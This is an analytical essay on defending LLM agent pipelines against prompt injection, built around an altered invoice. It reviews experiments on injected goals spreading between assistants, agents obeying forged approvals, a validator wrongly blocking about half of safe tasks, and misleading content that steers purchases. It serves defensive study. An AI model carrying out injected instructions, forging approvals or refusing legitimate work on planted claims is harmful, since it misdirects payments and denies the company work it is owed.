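The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

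The user had no right to change the billing file and did not steal a password or forge a request. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command to switch between them, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such capability to pass to the compiler.

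*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same situation for agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The payer has the company's authority to make payments, and the attacker supplies an account number, just as Tymshare's user supplied a file name. A capability that permits only a single payment to the paper merchant's registered account would stop the attack, but a capability that permits any payment up to €5,000 would not.

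Leong gave three models a file-deletion tool and had them read records with HMAC tags. In some trials, a legitimate tool had tagged a record containing an attacker's request. Deletions also required a separate token, which covered only one directory and which the models never saw.

| Record containing the attacker's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or untagged | All 750 rejected before a model read them |
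| Valid tag, no deletion token | Models attempted a deletion in 105 of 150 trials, and the system blocked every attempt |
| Valid tag, token for a different location | None of 83 attempted deletions went through |
| Valid tag, token covers the target | Deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials |

The checks rejected everything they were designed to reject. The 31 deletions in the last row had a valid tag and a valid token, and no rule prohibited them, so a better tag or token check would not lower the deletion rate. Leong used only 16 different attack texts for the trials with a token, so the exact rate could easily change with other wording or newer models.

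### How injected text spreads between agents

A manipulated reader is more dangerous if its messages also manipulate the checker and the payer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can achieve this without access to the channels between agents. The reader passes on the harmful text in its ordinary messages. If the pipeline signs those messages, every copy will have a valid signature.

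*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an injected goal spreads through files that AI assistants share with each other. Whether it kept spreading depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assistants adopted the attacker's goal 98% of the time, but the rate of full infection, which includes passing on the instruction to spread the goal, was 71%, because assistants often kept the goal but reworded that instruction. In groups of 30 assistants, the goal reached about one new assistant every two time steps. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker.

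A filter that looks for the hash of a known malicious message will miss a paraphrase of it. The signature on the paraphrase will identify the assistant that wrote it, so tracing the message back to the attacker's file requires a record of what that assistant had read.

Models may also trust other agents too readily. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that all 18 models they tested carried out a harmful request when it came from another agent. Of those models, 17 also obeyed the request from a user and 15 obeyed it from a document, so the evidence for special trust in other agents comes from only a few models. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a faulty agent falsely told others that one of their appointments had been cancelled. The others changed their plans, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation.

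A visible mark of trust could make this worse. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when the majority had no particular identity, and 23.5% of the time when its members had a safety credential. The study did not test signatures, but a label such as "signature verified" might have a similar effect on the checker. The pipeline can avoid this risk by verifying signatures outside the model and not showing the model the result.

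Some newer models are more careful. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents faced tasks that they could complete only by making a forbidden edit. In every episode with a fixed set of tools, Anthropic's Fable escalated the problem, even when it received a forged authorisation. When told that another agent had made the edit without punishment, it often called the report a trap or a prompt injection. OpenAI's Sol also made no forbidden edits after such reports. Fable had only six or seven episodes per condition, so the results show that models can resist this pressure, but not how reliably.

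One experiment seems to show that signatures stop injections from spreading between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a pipeline of six agents that analysed financial documents. Signing the messages between agents and recording their origin reduced successful injections through those messages from 31% to 2.8%, but injections through tool results stayed at 43%.

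The second figure is expected, since nobody had signed the attacker's text in the tool results. The first is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but one of the attacks they list is a compromised agent putting instructions in its own output, which its software would normally sign. Either the test messages lacked valid signatures or the record of their origin revealed the attack, and they do not say which. The result is good evidence that the defense works against an outsider who inserts messages between agents, but not that it works against an attacker who has fooled the agent that signs.

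### A compromised validator and a separate policy

Safin and colleagues studied whether compromising an agent leads to a harmful action. Their pipeline has a supervisor written in ordinary code, a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that approves or rejects the task, and an executor that can change a real database holding the headers of 1,000 emails from the Enron archive. The team ran each attack three times on all 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe, using the open model Gemma 4.

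The experiment compared an unprotected pipeline with one whose executor checked a single-use, HMAC-signed token for the task and a separate policy listing what the pipeline may do. In the first attack, the validator forged an approval for every task, and the attacker also had the secret for signing tokens. In the second, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a false claim that somebody had already approved the task.

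| Attack | Checks at the executor | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator forges approvals | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Validator forges approvals | On | 0% | 0% |
| Document contains a false approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Document contains a false approval | On | 0% | 49.1% |

In the second row, the validator was still compromised in every trial, but the executor refused to act on its approvals. The policy alone caused these refusals, since the token check offers no protection once an attacker has the signing secret. The comparison of the two checks used only one random seed, but chance has little effect on the outcome because the policy does not use the token or the validator's reasoning.

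The design of the tests guaranteed several of these results. For the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything without calling the language model, so a 100% compromise rate was inevitable. The main policy also copied the labels they used to score the tasks, so it could not miss an unsafe one. They therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, which also stopped every unsafe task. This is better evidence, although the same group wrote the list and the tasks.

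The handwritten list matched the safety labels for all 60 tasks using only the action and the resources involved, so the experiment included no unsafe tasks that required other information to recognise. None resembled the altered invoice, where the payer is allowed to make payments and only the account number is wrong. Leong's 31 deletions are closer to that case, and the permission check did not help with them.

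Only the second attack uses text to try to manipulate an agent, and it got no unsafe task approved, even without the checks. Instead, the validator treated the false approval as suspicious and blocked about half of the safe tasks. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% reflects variation in the model's judgment between runs. It was not a benefit of the checks, because they can only stop tasks that the validator has approved.

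Blocking safe tasks is harmful too. A criminal who wanted to disrupt the company could add clumsy false approvals to its suppliers' invoices, and the checker might then reject payments that the company owes. Valid signatures on the planner's instructions would not prevent this.

Safin and colleagues added a model call that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the text, which cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. But the validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), having approved none before. The policy stopped all three. The obviously false claims of approval had apparently made the validator reject tasks without assessing them properly, so a subtler injection might have fooled it more often.

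### What "Byzantine resistance" covers

Rajagopalan and Rao claim that authenticated prompts provide "protocol-level Byzantine resistance". They mean that an agent that holds a signing key and behaves maliciously still can't forge its parent's policy, widen its own permissions, reach a denied resource or corrupt another agent's context. They add that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

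With that qualification, the claim is reasonable, and in one respect it is stronger than the theorems on Byzantine agreement. Those theorems often assume a limit on the number of traitors, while a policy check works even if every agent is malicious, provided that the check is sound. But the check does not make the agents agree, and it allows any harmful action that the policy permits. Rajagopalan and Rao also list keeping operations within the user's original intent as a security goal, and they add a language model to judge intent because signatures and policies do not achieve this.

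The paper compares its design to fail-stop processors, which combine unreliable hardware with a dependable checker. The comparison works for actions the rules forbid, but not for a payment to the wrong account if no rule covers accounts.

Safin and colleagues' results do not contradict this narrower claim, since Rajagopalan and Rao's design also checks a policy before each action. It is still unclear how much the signatures add. Safin and colleagues kept their policy in a file next to the executor, where no agent could change it, so signatures added little protection. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, some of the limits come from the clerk's request and pass through several agents, so the enforcement point needs signatures to verify that nobody has changed them. Signatures are therefore probably worth more in a pipeline where users set their own limits than in one with a single fixed policy.

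An experiment could test this by running the same pipeline with signatures only, with a policy only, and with both. It would need attackers with different abilities, and it would need harmful actions that the policy permits as well as ones that it forbids. Suppose the policy is stored where no agent can change it. The arguments above then predict these results:

| Attacker | Harmful action | Signatures only | Policy only | Both |
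|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text that an agent reads | Forbidden | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Writes text that an agent reads | Permitted | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Changes messages but has no key | Forbidden | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Changes messages but has no key | Permitted | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Has an agent's key | Forbidden | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
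| Has an agent's key | Permitted | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

"Not stopped" means only the model's own judgment can stop the attack. The attacks should therefore use real injected text that the attackers can adapt to the defence, rather than a routine that replaces the agent. One team should write the policy and another the attacks. The researchers should also test Rajagopalan and Rao's model-based intent check separately, so that nobody credits its successes to the signatures. Safin and colleagues plan to test attackers who lack the signing secret, which would cover the third row and perhaps the fourth.

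The second row would show whether the narrow or the broad meaning of Byzantine resistance applies. If signed records of each instruction's origin reduced harmful payments with the intent check switched off, they would protect against manipulation itself. If they made no difference, the protection would come from the policy, and the signatures would keep outsiders from changing the messages and limits the policy relies on.

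## What harm remains when agents must read unsigned content

An attacker who can only write text for an agent to read can still cause any harm that the company's policies permit. The altered invoice was an unsigned text of this kind. If the company required a trusted party's signature on everything its agents read, its protection would depend on how much content anyone can realistically sign and whether signed content is reliable.

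### Faulty sensors and redundant radars

Lamport and colleagues considered a similar problem in which an input device is the commander and the processors that read from it are the lieutenants. Even if every processor is connected to the same wire, a faulty device can send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors therefore have to run an agreement algorithm to settle on one value, but that value may still be meaningless.

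"The Byzantine Generals Problem" recommends using several separate input devices for important data. A missile defence system, for example, should have several radars as well as several computing sites. The processors still need to agree on what each radar reported, or they might combine different sets of readings. If one of three radars is faulty and the processors take the median, the result always lies within the range of the two good readings.

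The invoice pipeline has two sources for the paper merchant's account number, the PDF and the supplier register. If they differ, the company knows something is wrong but not which source to believe. A phone call to the merchant would provide a third source. The sources also have to be independent, and they are not if the clerk has copied the attacker's bank details from an email into the register. A breakdown in one radar usually doesn't affect other radars, but an attacker can deliberately corrupt several sources.

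### Agreeing only on values that pass a test

Another approach is to restrict what the group may agree on. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues) notes that strong consensus guarantees little unless all honest participants propose the same value. If the only options are 0 and 1, the decision is always a value an honest participant proposed, because honest participants who disagree have proposed both. With more options, earlier protocols could fall back on a default value that no honest participant had proposed.

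Their solution, external validity, requires a test Q that all participants know and that a program can compute quickly. An honest participant may decide on a value v only if Q(v) is true. The value often comes with a proof, such as a signature. In the invoice pipeline, Q could compare the payment with the supplier register and the unpaid purchase orders, which is the same check that would let ordinary code endorse a payment. The proof could then include the register's signed entry. Four checkers that run this test in ordinary code could not agree to pay the attacker, even if the hidden text fooled all four models.

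Cachin and colleagues also describe a version that favours one of two decisions. If up to t participants may be dishonest, the group adopts the favoured decision whenever at least t + 1 honest participants propose it. The company could favour "refuse" and accept as proof a signed register entry that shows a different account. If at most one of four checkers is dishonest, two honest checkers who have this proof would be enough to stop the payment.

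External validity works only for questions a program can settle. A program can compare account numbers, but it can't determine whether the paper is any good or whether another supplier would have been better.

### Signing the content itself

A signature from the paper merchant would have exposed the change to its invoice. Some publishers already sign images and other media under the C2PA standard. According to Adobe Research, the standard's Content Credentials are signed metadata that can record which device or application created a file, what edits people made and whether they used generative AI.

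World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* compares C2PA provenance records to the documents that show an oil painting's past owners and notes that C2PA is not designed to check facts. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a forged invoice. A valid record can also be incomplete. Someone can open an AI-generated picture in an editing program that supports C2PA and save it with a record that mentions only the edit.

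Few images on the web have such records. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by a standards body for the news industry, had found them on only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Thirteen of the records were valid. Of the other two images, one had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network recompresses a file, and one had an expired certificate. An agent that accepted only images with valid records would have rejected 99.8% of the sample. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from a group that promotes the standard, describes the start of a shift from supporting it to relying on it.

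The records would be even less useful to an agent looking for facts than this small number suggests. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and OpenAI had signed six, presumably because its models had generated them.

Web pages and emails have weaker protection. Most web pages arrive over an encrypted connection that authenticates the server, but only the program that opened the connection can rely on this check, so the reader agent can't pass it to the checker as evidence, as it could with a transferable signature. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with DKIM, a standard that ties a message to the sender's domain. A DKIM signature can expose later changes to the message, but it doesn't help if the attacker has broken into the merchant's mailbox or signs messages from a similar-looking domain they registered.

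### Malicious software with valid signatures

Software publishers have used signatures for much longer, and their experience suggests what would happen if most documents were signed. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) analyses an attack from May 2026 on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. It had three steps:

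1. The attackers proposed a change to the code, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's own privileges.
2. Their code put malicious files in a cache that the project's release process would later use.
3. During the next release, the malicious files read a credential from the computer's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named the project's repository, release process and branch, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. The expected builder produced a valid signature while running under an attacker's influence, as a manipulated agent can.

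SLSA disputes reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. That level requires a platform to keep builds from poisoning each other's caches or reaching signing credentials, and the platform used here met only Level 2. Better isolation would have stopped this attack, but SLSA acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes the checks. The best warning sign was that both release runs had ended in failure. An alert about packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

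Criminals can also get certificates of their own. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that signed malware, including ransomware, for other criminals. The group opened hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud and used Microsoft's signing service to create more than a thousand certificates, which Microsoft has since revoked. The certificates were short-lived, which limits the damage from a stolen key but does little against a group that can keep getting new certificates.

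Add-ons for AI agents have had similar problems. AWS (2025) disclosed that an attacker had added malicious code to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Users received the code, but a syntax error prevented it from running. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious add-ons called skills on the ClawHub marketplace between February and May 2026, while two scanning services were screening it. Some of the skills carried out financial schemes through the agent's normal operation, and certain malware detectors miss such schemes.

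### Attacks that break no rule

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) studies texts that mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. It compares two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One tells the reader to ignore cheaper competitors, which is an instruction. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, which is harmful only if false. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the second advertisement because it contains none. The paper also cites fake eBay listings that warned human readers away and were meant to trick automated buyers.

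In the invoice pipeline, such attacks could do at least four kinds of harm without breaking a signature or exceeding a permission:

- **A false fact changes a decision.** The paper merchant bills €4,200 for 200 boxes but delivered only 150, and the payer agent pays the full amount, which is €1,050 too much.
- **A summary is biased.** The merchant's new contract begins with a discount and mentions a price rise near the end. The reader agent reports only the discount, and the clerk renews the contract.
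- **An agent chooses the wrong supplier.** The company has approved three paper suppliers, and a sentence in one catalogue persuades the planner to order from the most expensive.
- **An agent refuses to act.** A false notice states that the merchant is under investigation for fraud, and the checker blocks a payment that the company owes.

The first three could happen even if the merchant or supplier had signed every document.

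Schlichtkrull tested how often agents include misleading documents in their summaries for users. He gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios about finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products, each with a misleading document that the model could include or leave out. He then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

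| What the model received | Average share of documents passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 61.7% to 98.3% |
| The document and a refutation | 39% | 3.3% to 76.7% |
| The document and a warning about its source | 15% | 0% to 50.0% |
| The document, a refutation and a warning | 5% | 0% to 31.7% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more sceptical. Larger models were not consistently more careful than smaller ones.

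The improvement in the last row is a best case, because Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself. A real agent would have to find them, and he notes that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. The scenarios contained only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A company would also need to know how many genuine documents its agents reject.

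### The price of one sentence

A seller can influence an agent's choice of supplier without lying. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence is worth. They gave a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product at a price premium of g, the value of the sentence is

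PE = inf {g : S(g) ≤ ½}

that is, the smallest premium at which the model no longer prefers it.

Six of the added sentences each won at least 95% of the trials at equal prices, but the premiums that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a €4,200 order, the strongest of these sentences could hide an overcharge of nearly €900, and the weakest about €67. This is only a rough guide for the paper merchant, since the products were headphones and coffee machines and the main model was GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken.

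Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence about popularity may give the model useful information, so following it is not necessarily a mistake. But one of the largest premiums came from telling the model that 9 out of 10 buyers keep one product and 1 out of 10 returns the other. Both statements describe the same return rate, and signing them would not reduce their effect, because both can be true.

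The same problem can affect an agent's choice of tools. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) warns that a tool registry can become uninformative if nobody can verify the descriptions in it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between sellers on Amazon and found that targeted prompts could bring their choices closer to what the user needed. If only price matters, ordinary code can sort the offers, and the wording of the catalogue won't affect the result.

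### Checking whether a source may make a claim

PIPES, the screening system by Kariyappa and colleagues, provides some checks that fall between verifying signatures and checking facts. It uses a language model to check that each part of a tool's response has the kind of content that part normally contains and does not contradict a more trusted source.

If a tool returns fixed fields, its developer can write these expectations down in advance. Ordinary code checks strictly formatted fields, such as numbers, and PIPES then treats them as trusted when the model assesses the free text. For emails, files and web pages, the expectations come from what the agent was doing. If it opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, it should find a login code sent by GitHub. The email program's record of the authenticated sender helps to establish the source, so a signature on the message would be useful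 evidence. In the tests, PIPES deleted any part of a response that failed either check.

The attacker in these tests had ten attempts, could change one part of one response, and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table shows averages over six groups of tasks, with 195 attack cases in all.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Gemma 4 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemma 4 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Luna |
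|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| A model reviews each action | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 86.5% |

Reviewing actions worked less well because an action often looks correct to a reviewer who believes the same false facts as the agent. For example, if a restaurant has given itself a false rating, ordering from it still looks like following the user's request for the highest-rated restaurant.

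PIPES clearly did best in these tests, but they differ from the case of the altered invoice. In half the task groups, Kariyappa and colleagues let the attacker change only free text, not fields such as prices, because code can check a number's format. But an account number can have the right format and still belong to a criminal. If the file tool returned it as a separate field, PIPES might treat it as trusted. The researchers acknowledge that a false value can pass if it is the expected kind of information, comes from the expected source and does not conflict with a more trusted value. They also used Gemma 4 as both the attacker and the screening model, so a stronger attacker might find more gaps.

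PIPES would probably still flag the altered invoice for the false claim that the finance office approved it, but an attacker who knew about PIPES would leave that claim out.

### Which controls catch which attacks

The table compares these controls on the original invoice attack and the four kinds of harm. "Strict labels" means the pipeline blocks every consequential action that untrusted text has influenced. The PIPES column is an inference from the design of PIPES, which nobody has tested on these cases.

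| Attack | Signatures and permissions | Strict labels | PIPES | A check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice contains the attacker's account number | Miss it | Block the payment, but also genuine ones | May miss it | Compare the account with the supplier register |
| The merchant bills for boxes it did not deliver | Miss it | Block the payment, but also genuine ones | Probably misses it | Compare the invoice with the warehouse's delivery record |
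| The summary leaves out a price rise | Miss it | Miss it if the clerk makes the decision | Probably misses it | Compare the new price list with the old one |
| A catalogue steers the planner to an expensive supplier | Miss it | Block the order, but also sensible ones | May catch claims about other suppliers | Sort equivalent offers by price in ordinary code |
| A false notice makes the checker refuse a payment | Miss it | Miss it, because they restrict only actions | May catch it if the sender lacks authority | Alert a person to every overdue payment |

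Most of the checks in the last column use a record that the attacker did not write. These checks work only if the company keeps such records and protects them separately. For example, the warehouse's delivery record would be useless as a check if an agent filled it in from the merchant's invoice.

Systems that rely on blocking have the most trouble with attacks meant to cause a refusal. Safin and colleagues found that false claims of approval made their validator reject about half of the safe tasks, and every added check gives an attacker another way to trigger a refusal. A person who reviews overdue payments can correct some wrongful refusals, but an attacker who causes hundreds of them could use up that person's time.

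### What defenders of signing concede

Defenders of signing accept much of this. Keyfactor calls prompt signing "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends further controls, including limits on what each signer may authorise, a model that looks for dangerous instructions, and human review of high-stakes actions. It also advises that inputs that are awkward to sign probably belong under other controls.

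This position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Keyfactor's claim that prompt signing addresses the weakness behind prompt injection at its root. Indirect injections arrive in retrieved documents and tool results, which Keyfactor places outside the scope of signing.

Signed content would still be useful because it would expose altered files and limit false invoices to people who control a trusted key. A merchant that signs a false delivery claim also creates evidence against itself. These benefits are largest when the company knows its suppliers and can stop buying from a dishonest one. They are much smaller when an agent searches the open web, where most authors are strangers and can easily create new identities.

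### How to show that the remaining harm is small

A low attack success rate would not be enough, because one success may cost €67 or the company's entire balance. Let N be the number of decisions in a year, p the chance that an attack changes one of them, and L the most that a changed decision can cost. Then

expected loss ≤ N × p × L

The value of p depends on attackers, who improve, but the company can lower L with rules that don't depend on a model's judgment. Suppose it orders paper 50 times a year with a budget of €600 per order, and suitable paper costs €400. If the paper arrives and is as described, the company can waste at most €200 per order, or €10,000 a year, even if sellers fool the agent every time. Without a budget, the loss has no such limit. The harm from refusing a payment may also depend little on the amount.

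For decisions where L stays high, the company would need evidence about p. In a convincing test, independent attackers who can adapt would write false and misleading documents that permit a harmful but authorised action. The test would also include genuine documents, to count how many the agents wrongly reject. The company should then compare the agents' results with those of human clerks working from the same documents, since Schlichtkrull cites research in which even experts did no better than chance at detecting deception. Agents might be safer than clerks on account numbers, which code can compare, and worse on sales claims.

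Records of reported fraud would understate the harm, because a clerk who never sees the cheaper offer has nothing to report. The company could instead have auditors take a random sample of decisions and redo them using the original documents and independent records. If they found no errors in 1,000 decisions, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%. This estimate would cover only the attacks that occurred during the sampled period and the errors that the auditors could recognise.
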